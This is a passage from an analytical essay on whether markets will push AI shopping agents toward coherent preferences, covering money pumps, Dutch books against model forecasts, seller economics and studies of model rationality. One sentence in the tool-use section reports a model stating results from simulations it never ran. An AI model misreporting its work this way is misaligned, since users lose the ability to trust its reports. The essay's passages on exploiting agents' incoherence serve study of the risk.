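Developers can also create the pressure themselves. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained a language model against an artificial trader that bet on contradictions in its probabilities. The training cut the trader's guaranteed profit from one kind of contradiction by a factor of about a hundred. Developers don't have to wait for real bets to lose money, either. Andrews and Sarkar found their Dutch books using only the models' stated probabilities and linear programming, a standard way to calculate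 the best combination of bets.

### What the four differences add

The differences between people and AI agents strengthen this case, though most of the steps here are inferences. The first difference is that a method for exploiting one agent may work on many. The imaginary grocery trader needed a separate plan for each household. A seller who learns how to lead one copy of a shopping agent through a losing series of trades could try the same series on every other copy, and it would work on those that share the flaw.

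The seller could also practice in private. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that people can run an AI in many copies at once, wipe its memory and read its code. The subject in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment saw what was going on after a single round. A fresh copy of a model remembers nothing of the previous round, so a seller could repeat the scheme with small changes until it worked. If the model is free to download, the seller can do this without the developer or the principals knowing. If it runs only on the developer's servers, the developer may notice the tests. The seller may also not know a principal's private instructions to her agent, which could make the real agent behave differently from the copy.

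Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyze games in which one side can pay to simulate an AI agent before dealing with it. Simulation can help both sides if lack of trust is the only obstacle to a deal. In their example, a woman can pay $7,000 to check whether an AI money manager has instructions to steal her savings. Without simulation there would be no deal, but in one equilibrium with it, she gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. In a zero-sum game, however, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator benefits. A money pump is close to zero-sum, because the counterparty's profit comes from the principal's money.

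An agent can limit what the simulator learns by choosing at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Knowing those probabilities doesn't help its opponent. Randomness protects a shopping agent much less if it falls for a trick a fifth of the time, because a seller who meets thousands of copies can try the trick on all of them.

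A developer who learns of a flaw from one customer could issue a patch that protects all customers, whereas Chu and Chu's subjects each had to go through losing trades before they changed their answers. Customers could also drop a bad agent much faster than markets drive out bad traders, since a household could replace its shopping agent in an afternoon.

Finally, AI counterparties don't get tired, and they can afford to pursue small gains. Security researcher Bruce Schneier predicted in *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021) that AI systems would find and exploit vulnerabilities in economic and social systems at unprecedented speed and scale. One reason may be the cost of labor. Suppose a salesperson paid $20 an hour needs three minutes to lead a customer through a trick that brings in 50 cents. The labor costs $1, so the trick loses money. If an AI seller can do it for 2 cents' worth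 of computing, the trick makes 48 cents.

### How long a flaw must last for the search to pay

*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, points out that an agent may be exploitable in theory without suffering much exploitation in practice. One reason is that finding the flaw may cost more than it earns. Let F be the cost of finding it and g the profit from each successful use, after running costs. Let r be the number of encounters the seller has each day, and s the share of those encounters in which the flaw appears. The seller then earns g·s·r a day, and gets the cost of the search back after

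F ÷ (g·s·r) days.

The search is profitable only if the flaw lasts longer than that. The numbers below are invented. In the first row, the search costs $5,000, each success earns 50 cents, and the seller meets 10,000 agents a day. The share of 0.2 could mean that 40% of those agents run the flawed model and half of these fall for the trick.

| | Cost of search | Share with flaw | Encounters | Earnings | Days or years to break even |
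|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running a popular model | $5,000 | 0.2 | 10,000 a day | $1,000 a day | 5 days |
| Agents running a rarer model | $5,000 | 0.02 | 10,000 a day | $100 a day | 50 days |
| One person | $5,000 | 0.2 | 10 a year | $1 a year | 5,000 years |
| One person, very cheap search | $5 | 0.2 | 10 a year | $1 a year | 5 years |

Nobody would spend $5,000 to study one person who shops ten times a year, and even $5 would be a poor investment. But the seller would also break even in five days on human customers if 10,000 of them a day made the same mistake as often as the agents do. The gyms profited from human customers because so many of them overestimated how often they would go. Copying matters because it can make even a rare quirk that common.

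The seller's profit depends on how quickly the developer patches the flaw. If the flaw in the first row lasts 30 days, the seller earns $30,000, or $25,000 after paying for the search. If the developer patches it after three days, the seller loses $2,000. A reputation for quick patches might therefore discourage sellers from searching at all. That deterrent would be weaker if AI tools cut the cost of a search to $500, because the seller would then break even in half a day.

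### Rivals, detection and who pays

The formula assumes that only one seller exploits the flaw. If five sellers found it and split the encounters equally, each would need 25 days to break even. They might also compete by offering the agents better terms, which would reduce g. In the competitive market of Laibson and Yariv's theorem, that competition would eliminate the profit from a money pump. A seller who expected this might never look for flaws, and the agents would be safe without being any more coherent. The calculation applies better to a seller with few rivals, such as the owner of a platform where many agents have to shop.

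It also treats how long the flaw lasts as fixed, when heavy use may shorten that time. Suppose the developer notices the problem and patches it once total losses reach $20,000. The seller in the first row would have 20 days and clear $15,000. A seller with ten times as many encounters would clear the same amount in two days. More copies would bring the money in sooner without increasing the total. A seller could try to escape notice by taking 10 cents each time instead of 50, but would then need 25 days to break even.

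Even a flaw that is very profitable to exploit may create little pressure toward coherence, depending on who loses the money. In the first row, 2,000 agents a day each lose 50 cents, which adds up to $365,000 a year. If all the agents worked for one company, it would pay $20,000 for a patch. If they worked for thousands of different shoppers, hardly any shoppers would find it worth complaining, and the developer wouldn't lose anything directly. The developer would have a financial reason to act only if customers found out and threatened to leave, or if a court made it pay. The case for strong pressure is therefore most convincing for firms that run many agents with their own money and can change the software themselves, such as trading firms.

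## The case that the pressure is weaker or pushes elsewhere

There are two reasons to doubt that markets will push AI agents hard toward coherence. Incoherent agents may lose little, because nobody exploits them or because rival sellers compete the profits away. Or agents may lose a great deal, but to lies, planted instructions and sellers with market power, which hurt coherent agents just as much. Principals can ignore incoherence in the first case, but in the second they have a serious problem that more consistent preferences won't solve.

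### Organizations that get by with inconsistent preferences

Some organizations have stayed exploitable despite fierce competition. Bales gives the example of company boards, which often decide by majority vote. Suppose one director ranks three suppliers, from best to worst, as Z, X, Y, another ranks them X, Y, Z, and a third ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director is consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. In theory someone could charge the board for each switch to a supplier the majority prefers, until it returned to its original supplier. Boards still use majority votes, so presumably this rarely happens, or voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

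Democracies have a similar weakness. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Yet democracies compete successfully with rival states.

Bales calls these arguments "handwavey", and they probably apply only partly to shopping agents. A board largely sets its own agenda and its members can remember what they decided last month, while a shopping agent gets many of its options from people who want its money. Still, the examples show that an inconsistency can survive competition for a very long time.

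Bales argues more generally that an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. Someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be in a position to do it. Even an obvious flaw in those preferences may not give anyone a way to exploit the agent. He imagines an AI that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so would pay a fixed sum to avoid even the tiniest chance of it, which violates continuity. A swindler might promise it infinite value in return for £100. But the AI would probably refuse, because it would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether some other use of the £100 had a better chance of doing infinite good.

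### What consistency costs

Removing incoherence takes time that a developer could spend on something else. Bales suggests that it might be better to teach an AI more about finance, since better-informed investors can take its money even if its preferences are consistent. Suppose a shopping agent's circular preferences cost its users $20,000 a year, and its trust in fake reviews costs them $200,000. A developer with time to fix only one problem should fix the trust in fake reviews. Bales acknowledges that this tradeoff could disappear if developers had enough resources to fix everything.

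Full consistency also takes a lot of computation. An agent planning a trip might face 30 uncertain yes-or-no facts, such as whether a train will be late or a museum will be open. These can combine in more than a billion ways, and an agent that calculated expected utility in full detail would have to consider them all. Some researchers argue that the problem is just as hard for an agent that only behaves as if it had done the calculation. Bales doesn't think this is decisive, because an agent can approximate the answer or use a cruder picture of the world. If it considered only ten of the facts, it would face just 1,024 combinations, but it would have to ignore the other 20 facts, some of which may matter.

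An AI with cyclic preferences faces a more surprising problem when it trains its successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to reverse or leave out one of its own preferences in the successor, which may then spend resources on a change the original AI considers for the worse. Human principals could have the same problem. Gustafsson's coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. A developer could make the drinker's agent consistent by having it prefer one lump to three. The agent might then spend her money to replace three lumps with one, giving her coffee she likes less.

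Consistency may also be harder for more capable systems. Bales cites work by the psychologist Keith Stanovich suggesting that many animals come closer to obeying the axioms than people do. One explanation is that people draw finer distinctions, which gives their preferences more chances to conflict. An agent that recognizes five kinds of hotel room has 10 groups of three in which its preferences could form a cycle, while one that recognizes 50 kinds has 19,600.

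Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He still expects the pressure to avoid it to move AI closer to maximizing expected utility, though perhaps not very close. He raises the possibility that AI will lose only the flaws that humans can exploit. That would be reassuring if AI agents dealt only with human sellers, but less so if another AI could find the remaining flaws.

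### Agents with no preference between two options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the money-pump argument for completeness, one of the four rules behind expected utility. Suppose a travel agent program has no preference between a seaside hotel and a mountain hotel, both at $200 a night. A $1 discount on either would settle the choice if the program were indifferent, but even a $20 discount may not settle it if the program's preferences are incomplete. Many principals will leave their agents with gaps like this. Someone who asks for "a nice weekend away" hasn't said how much a sea view is worth. Hadfield and Koh point out that specifying preferences over every possible choice is generally infeasible, and ask when an agent should fill the gaps itself and when it should check with the person.

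These gaps look easy to exploit. The program has booked the seaside hotel at $200. It accepts a swap to the mountain hotel at $200, then a swap back to the seaside hotel at $220, so it ends up paying $20 more for the room it started with.

Thornley answers that the program's preferences never forced it to accept either swap. It can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the seaside hotel at $200, the program won't take it at $220. It stays in the mountains and loses nothing, because it doesn't consider the mountains any worse.

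*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sides with Thornley against Gustafsson and notes that many decision theorists don't regard completeness as a requirement of rationality. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops the idea formally, with a rule for choosing among whole plans instead of single trades. Petersen's standard is stricter than never being forced into a sure loss, since agents should also never accept one voluntarily or pass up a sure gain.

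Thornley's rule works best for an agent that knows which trades are coming. Suppose the program turns down both hotels at $200 in favor of a city apartment. The apartment booking is then cancelled, and both hotels now cost $220. Each is worse than the same hotel at $200, which the program turned down, so the rule excludes both. The program has to break the rule or leave its user with nowhere to stay. This isn't a money pump, because a coherent agent that didn't foresee the cancellation would also end up paying $220.

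Lack of foresight does more damage if the agent's preferences also violate transitivity. Suppose it prefers laptop A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C. A seller offers it A or C at the same price, and it happens to pick C. It then pays a cent to swap C for B, and another cent to swap B for A. An agent that foresaw these trades would have taken A at the start and saved the 2 cents.

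Thornley has conceded that this pump seems to work on agents that don't know what trades they will be offered. He is also now less confident that advanced AI would know this, so there may be some reason to expect it to have transitive preferences. He hasn't withdrawn his claim about completeness. The concession looks significant for shopping agents, because they seldom know what a seller will offer next.

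The rule also requires the agent to remember which offers it has refused. If one copy of an agent turns down the seaside hotel on Monday and a fresh copy takes over on Tuesday, the second copy can't use that refusal as a reason to avoid the $220 offer. The software around the model could fix this by keeping a list of refused offers, but as the list grows, the agent can act on fewer of the gaps in its preferences. Thornley accepts that an agent following his rule would behave as if its preferences were complete once it had turned down a wide enough range of options, but he thinks that might take a very long time or never happen.

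*Why Not Subagents?* describes another way the gaps in an agent's preferences might close. One can think of an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each know exactly what they want. Suppose one swap is worth $10 to the first member and costs the second $1, while another swap does the reverse. If each member can veto a swap, neither goes through. But if they agree in advance to accept both, each comes out $9 ahead, and the committee starts to act as if it had a single set of preferences. An agent might therefore have a reason to become more coherent even in a market with no exploiters, because it would otherwise miss out on these gains. In practice, its developer would probably have to arrange the bargain.

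None of this protects an agent with cyclic preferences. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a scheme that exploits such an agent even if it can see every offer coming. Unlike earlier schemes of this kind, it doesn't assume that the agent would still trust its own future rationality after making an irrational choice. Bales suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences also succeeds as a guide to how AI will behave, though he doesn't argue this in detail. The safest conclusion is that gaps in an agent's preferences can be harmless if it keeps track of what it has refused, and that cycles are more dangerous.

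### Whether competition would protect AI agents

Even an agent with exploitable preferences may lose nothing if sellers compete for its business, as Laibson and Yariv proved for consumers whose tastes change over time. Their theorem holds when trading is free, a condition that AI agents may in some ways fit better than people do. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to cut the cost of trading substantially by comparing prices and doing market research on their own. An agent could ask 50 providers for quotes in less time than a person takes to visit one website.

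The theorem's other conditions may be harder to meet, including the condition that buyers predict future prices correctly. This makes sense for one shopper in a large market, whose change of mind doesn't move prices. It makes less sense if, say, half the buyers of computing time are copies of the same model. If they all change their minds on Wednesday and want more hours that day, the price of those hours will rise. An agent that didn't foresee its own change of mind probably didn't foresee the price increase either. Hadfield and Koh similarly argue that, in markets generally, AI buyers' mistakes leave prices undistorted if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. Copies may make correlated mistakes that don't cancel out, even when each one spends very little.

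The theorem also doesn't obviously cover an agent with circular preferences. In Laibson's account of a competitive market, everyone picks what seems best to them at the time. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has no best option. Competition might still help by driving down the fee for each swap, but that extends the theorem's logic, and Laibson and Yariv did not prove it.

Competition also does not protect buyers who misjudge what they are buying. Laibson describes a model in which many sellers offer identical products and each buyer estimates each product's value with some random error. Buyers pick the product that looks like the best deal, which tends to be one they have overrated, so sellers can charge extra. The next table shows how the markup over cost falls as more sellers enter, with the markup for ten sellers set at 1.

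| Number of sellers | Errors spread evenly between fixed limits | Errors follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.32 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, even a million sellers can charge about a third of the markup that ten would. Unlike most shoppers, an AI agent can assess each product several times and take the average. In Laibson's model the markup is proportional to the size of the errors, so averaging nine independent assessments would cut both to a third. But averaging won't help if the agent makes the same mistake every time.

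Competition among sellers may also do little for the principal if one platform decides what the agent sees. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents could be systematically biased toward certain marketplaces. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 sellers but shows the agent only three offers, and sellers pay for those places. If each sale to an inconsistent agent brings in an extra $2, sellers will pay nearly $2 more per sale to appear. Competition leaves the sellers with no unusual profit, but the extra money goes to the platform instead of back to the principal.

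An agent can escape this if it is free to shop elsewhere. The theorem is therefore more reassuring for an agent that can buy from anyone than for one that a marketplace provides for its own site. Hadfield and Koh add that if firms' costs keep falling as they use more AI agents, their industries will tend to become more concentrated. Shopping agents might then have fewer rival sellers to choose from.

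### Losses that consistency wouldn't prevent

A seller who can't money-pump an agent can turn to fraud or some other method, which is one reason Bales thinks coherence is a weaker defense than it seems. Sometimes the agent's preferences are consistent but wrong. An agent that always books the cheapest flight is coherent, but it serves a traveler badly if they would gladly pay $30 more to avoid leaving at 5 a.m. Hadfield and Koh observe that developers train AI systems to optimize but can't be sure what the systems are optimizing. A seller who learned that an agent looked only at the fare could advertise a very low one and charge heavily for bags.

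High prices are another example. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence that this has also happened in real markets. A coherent buyer facing those prices has no better choice than an incoherent one.

Avoiding such losses requires abilities other than consistency. In Laibson's bank example, careful customers spend $10 worth of effort to avoid $40 in hidden fees. An AI agent might avoid the fees by reading the terms for a few cents. If every customer had such an agent, the bank would have no unwary customers left, and the price of an account would rise from $30 to its true cost of $50. The agents would end the exploitation by reading the terms, whether or not their preferences were coherent.

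Markets may even reward agents for departing from their principals' preferences. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI biases its recommendations to bring down a monopolist's price. Suppose, for example, that a product costs nothing to make, and half the customers value it at $10 and the other half at $4. The monopolist charges $10 and earns an average of $5 per customer, since only half of them buy. At $4 everyone would buy, but it would earn only $4 per customer.

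If every customer's agent refuses to pay more than $7, the monopolist can earn at most $3.50 per customer, averaged over all customers, by selling only to the keener half. It therefore drops the price to $4 and sells to everyone, and the keener customers each gain $6. The low price depends on the monopolist expecting the agents to refuse, so turning down an $8 offer may not be a mistake, even when the agent's principal would have been happy to pay.

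Bargaining creates a similar incentive. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often does better with a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is, and that developers can shape an AI's preferences more freely than anyone can shape a human employee's. If every principal uses such a negotiator, the negotiators may become so stubborn that they miss deals that would have benefited both sides. Competition would then have strongly shaped the agents' preferences without making them more coherent.

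### Where the case for strong pressure is weakest

The weakest step in the case for strong pressure is the inference that agents will become coherent because sellers will look for their flaws. A seller who studies an agent will use whatever makes the most money. If a misleading product description brings in $5 each time and a money pump brings in 50 cents, the seller will use the description. The developer will then hear complaints about misleading descriptions and work on those. After several rounds, the agent may be much harder to cheat but just as incoherent as before.

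Defenders of strong pressure can reply that the easy tricks will run out. Once a developer has dealt with misleading descriptions, the 50-cent pump may be the best method sellers have left, so the pressure toward coherence would still come, but later. This reply is less convincing if sellers keep inventing new deceptions faster than developers can deal with them.

They can also point out that a seller who lies about a product risks a lawsuit, while a money pump involves no lies, only a series of offers that the agent accepts. A respectable company that wouldn't consider fraud might therefore consider a money pump. The gyms and credit card companies that profited from customers' mistakes did so with ordinary contracts. For companies like these, a flaw they can exploit legally for 50 cents could be worth more than one they can exploit only illegally for $5.

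Bales's argument about costs is also weaker when applied to modest repairs than to complete immunity from exploitation. A developer doesn't have to make an agent consistent about every possible choice to stop it from paying to swap hotels in a circle. The developer could write one software check, used by every copy of the agent, that compares each new booking with the ones the agent has already given up. Bales allows for this, since he expects the most improvement where exploitation is a serious risk. Grace, arguing from the other side, claims only that incoherent agents face some force toward coherence. They disagree less about whether AI agents face such pressure than about how much it will accomplish, and neither has measured it.

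## Whether AI agents are incoherent in ways that could be exploited

AI models often contradict themselves when researchers ask them related questions in separate conversations. They contradict themselves much less when they can see their earlier answers or reason before replying. A seller can use these contradictions to repeatedly extract money from an agent only if they persist under the conditions in which the agent spends money. So far, researchers have mostly measured them in forecasts and hypothetical choices.

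### Betting against a model's forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models to forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, for 100 stock-date pairs between August and December 2025. The models saw the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, but not its name. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. A move counted as large if it was more than one standard deviation, a measure of how much the stock usually moves in a day. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "any rise" or "a small move in either direction". The researchers asked about each event in a new conversation, to imitate ordinary use, in which many people ask questions without seeing each other's answers.

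They then treated each probability as a price at which the model would buy or sell a bet. A linear program searched for the bets that would guarantee the largest profit:

max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ·(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens when the return lands in range j, and 0 if it doesn't. The "min" gives the bettor's worst outcome for a given set of bets, and the "max" gives the best such outcome across all allowed sets of bets. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could make any sure profit as large as they liked.

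In one unusually incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for a small move in either direction. The first two add up to 0.7833, when they should add up to the third. A bettor could therefore buy a $100 ticket on a small fall from the model for $40.00 and one on a small rise for $38.33, then sell it a $100 ticket on either for $81.67, keeping $3.34. If the stock makes a small move, he collects $100 on one of his tickets and owes $100 on the ticket he sold. If it makes a large move, none of the tickets pays. The three tickets have a total face value of $300, so his sure profit is about $0.011 per dollar of face value. That rate matches the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, which is to raise the first two probabilities by about 0.011 each and lower the third by the same amount.

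The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less between models, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, which included newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models aren't always more coherent. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a sure profit of at least 1% in 6 of the 100 cases.

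Andrews and Sarkar found that small changes to the question could greatly change a model's coherence. They added notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as a remark that the requester's phone battery was at 70%, and some of these notes raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from an expression of optimism and a guess of 70% from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting. Giving the model the frequency with which past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but instructing it to count them itself and use the results as a starting point made it less so. A shopping agent reads product descriptions, reviews and its principal's messages, so it may be less coherent at work than in a test without such text.

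Nobody could have traded on these forecasts, because the models had no money and hadn't offered to take bets. To collect the $3.34, a bettor would need an agent that quotes prices on all three events and honors them across separate conversations. The agent would also have to buy and sell at the same price. If it sold each ticket for $1.50 more than its estimate and bought each for $1.50 less, the bettor would lose $1.16. A margin that small would do little to protect a model as incoherent as Mistral Small 3.2.

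### Whether separate conversations belong to one chooser

The contradictions nearly vanished when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in one message. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar effect with forecasts about politics, technology and entertainment. The researchers tested whether three models gave the same probability to an event described in two ways, whether the probabilities of a full set of alternatives added up to one, and whether a broad event was at least as likely as a narrower one. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. In separate conversations, the models failed more than half the time on almost every combination of model and test. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30.

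For exploitation, it is more useful to ask whose money is at stake than whether each conversation has its own chooser. Suppose Ann's agent starts a new conversation for every purchase. In the morning it buys a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and in the afternoon it buys one for 60 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. Like the man in Peterson's example, Ann is sure to lose 10 cents. Perhaps the two conversations are no more incoherent than two people who disagree about the weather, but she loses the money either way.

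Now suppose Ann's agent buys the first ticket and Bob's agent buys the second. The seller still makes a sure 10 cents, but neither Ann nor Bob faces a sure loss, because each has made only one bet, at a price their own agent rated as fair. So contradictions between conversations expose a principal to a Dutch book when she pays for both bets and her agent keeps no record from one conversation to the next. An agent that keeps a list of its purchases is in a situation closer to the single-conversation tests, in which the stronger models did well.

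These results can't show whether models are more or less coherent than people. An experimenter can't wipe a volunteer's memory between questions, and the grocery study measured waste as a share of spending, which isn't comparable to profit per dollar staked.

### Whether next-word prediction makes incoherence unavoidable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models will always be open to Dutch books and money pumps because they work by predicting the next word. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software then picks the likeliest word or draws one at random according to those probabilities. Goldstein imagines asking a model about two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model's probabilities for its possible answers reflect three views of the matter:

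| View | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the software picks the most likely answer, the model answers 30% for A and 40% for B, as in view 1. But it answers 30% for "A or B", because views 2 and 3 both give that answer and have a combined weight of 0.6. A bookie can sell the model $100 tickets on A and B for $70 in total and buy a $100 ticket on "A or B" from it for $30. The model loses $40 whatever happens, because it owes the bookie anything its own tickets pay. A person with the same doubts could average the three views and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up. Drawing answers at random makes the problem worse, because the model can then give different answers to the same question.

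The argument assumes that the model's probabilities for its answers to related questions are consistent, and that they stay spread over several answers. Goldstein defends the second assumption by noting that human writing is varied, so a model trained to predict it does best by spreading its probability over several answers. He mentions that developers also train models by reinforcement, which rewards the answers they prefer, but he seems too quick to dismiss this as irrelevant. A model trained to predict what people write about prices should spread its probability over many prices, but a model rewarded only for finding the right price does best by putting nearly all its probability on one. If it did this for every question and its answers were consistent, Goldstein's construction wouldn't work. Its answers might not be consistent, though, especially if developers reward each one separately.

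The stock forecasts suggest that models can be incoherent for reasons other than random variation in their answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, with settings that allowed its answers to vary, and it gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging the five answers helped only a little. Goldstein correctly expected contradictions between separate conversations, but his explanation relies on the model having several likely answers to a question, and here it usually had one.

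An agent with tools can avoid some of the problem by leaving the calculation to a program and copying the result. Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins. A model had to work out which of eight classes a protein belonged to, updating its probabilities after each experiment. Even when the problem had an exact solution, the models did badly without reasoning, though they came close to the correct probabilities with it. On a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported results from simulations it had never run. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and did about as well as an ideal reasoner. However, the researchers supplied all the probabilities needed for the calculation, and a program can't calculate how much a principal would enjoy a sea view without being given what the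 view is worth to her.

Goldstein accepts that a model can be coherent within one conversation, because it can make each answer consistent with earlier ones. This resembles Thornley's rule for agents with gaps in their preferences, which also depends on remembering earlier choices. The argument that agents are incoherent is therefore most convincing for an agent that has no tools and starts afresh with every decision, and much weaker for one that keeps records and calculates in code.

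### Tests of preferences

Early tests suggested that models had almost perfectly transitive preferences. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 a total of 60,000 choices between simple gambles that psychologists had designed to test whether people's choices form cycles. Only 11 of 600 statistical tests showed substantial evidence of intransitivity, and all 11 involved versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

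This result is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and had to answer without reasoning first. The test was also easy to pass, because Song and colleagues combined each model's choices from both orders of presentation. A model that always picked whichever gamble came first would appear to choose each gamble half the time, which satisfies both definitions of transitivity that they used.

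*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that combining choices can hide a great deal. The researchers asked five newer models, with reasoning switched off, which of two moral wrongs was worse. The wrongs were of seven kinds, including physical harm and disloyalty, which makes 21 pairs. The researchers repeated the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

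In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers the model favored for each pair all fit a single ranking. The model favored those answers with a probability of at least 90% in only 8 sets. Reversing the order in which options were presented changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged all of a model's choices, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

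Agents don't buy and sell moral wrongs, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a shopping agent's preferences would form a cycle. The effect of presentation order is more worrying, because in a shop the seller usually decides which product the agent sees first.

Models do better when they can reason. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four rules behind expected utility:

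- *Completeness.* They asked each question twice with the options swapped. A changed answer counted as a failure, and so did a refusal to compare the options.
- *Transitivity.* They asked about every pair in a set of three options and looked for cycles.
- *Continuity.* They offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent chooser switches to the gamble once and doesn't switch back.
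- *Independence.* They added the same chance of a third outcome to both options and checked that the model's preference stayed the same.

Tak and colleagues found that models across several families and sizes followed the rules more often when they wrote out their reasoning first. The study compared reasoning with no reasoning, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning would help further. In the continuity and independence tests, the models were also told to maximize their money, so they could pass by arithmetic alone, whereas a request to find a nice hotel gives an agent no such calculation to do.

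In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared different amounts of reasoning in GPT-5. They asked the model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about the patient, then learning whether the patient really had the condition shouldn't help someone who already knows that probability predict the diagnosis. The next table shows how much it did help, as a percentage reduction in prediction error. Lower numbers mean the model's diagnoses fitted its stated probabilities better.

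| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Crying in children | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| Fever in children | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Diabetes | 2.8% | 0.2% |

Yamin and colleagues found that more reasoning brought GPT-5's choices closer to its stated probabilities on all four tasks. But GPT-5 and the two other models in the study still failed a strict statistical test of that match on every task. The researchers also tested whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another, and no model did consistently better than the rest. Reasoning may therefore bring an agent's choices into line with its stated beliefs without making those beliefs coherent. The researchers mention that more than half of the people in an earlier experiment failed a related test, but that test was too different to show whether people or models are more consistent.

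### Random variation and stable cycles

Some inconsistent choices come from stable circular preferences, and others from preferences that change at random from one conversation to the next. Goldstein describes a model that could show either kind. It ranks three options in the order ABC with probability 0.4, and in the orders BCA, CAB and CBA with probability 0.2 each. When choosing between two options, it therefore favors A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6. If the software always picks the most likely answer, the model has a stable cycle and will pay for every swap around it. If the software draws answers at random, the model accepts each of those swaps 60% of the time.

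A seller can also make money from an agent whose preferences vary randomly, and needs only two products, A and B. Suppose the seller makes each offer in a new conversation and charges 10 cents a swap, and the agent accepts whenever it favors the product it doesn't have. If the agent favors A 60% of the time, the seller needs an average of 1.7 offers to move it from B to A and 2.5 to move it back, and so collects 20 cents for about every 4.2 offers.

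| How the agent chooses | Offers per round trip | Average fee per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Favors A 50% of the time | 4 | 5 cents |
| Favors A 60% of the time | 4.2 | 4.8 cents |
| Favors A 90% of the time | 11.1 | 1.8 cents |
| Favors A 99% of the time | 101 | 0.2 cents |
| Stable cycle of three products | 3 | 10 cents |

The table probably exaggerates what a seller could earn from random variation. An agent that favors A only half the time may hardly care which product it has, so a 10-cent fee would usually make it refuse the swap. An agent whose preferences form a stable cycle may have strong preferences at every step and pay much more. The seller also needs refusals to cost nothing and the agent to forget each swap before the next offer.

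Operators can reduce random variation by asking the model several times and taking the majority answer. If an agent favors A 90% of the time, taking the majority of three answers raises this to about 97% and cuts the seller's average fee from 1.8 cents to about 0.5. But this would backfire on Goldstein's model. With enough votes, A would almost always beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, so random variation would become a stable cycle. Majority voting also produced a cycle for the company board choosing between suppliers.

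Real models seem to show both kinds of inconsistency, and perhaps others. Wasson and colleagues checked whether each of 60 sets of choices could have come from drawing at random among several consistent rankings, and only 13 could have. At least 11 sets fitted neither this description nor a single ranking. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictory forecasts look more like the stable kind, since the model usually repeated them exactly. Someone who found a contradiction could expect to get it again by asking the same questions.

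### Markets in which AI traders did better than people

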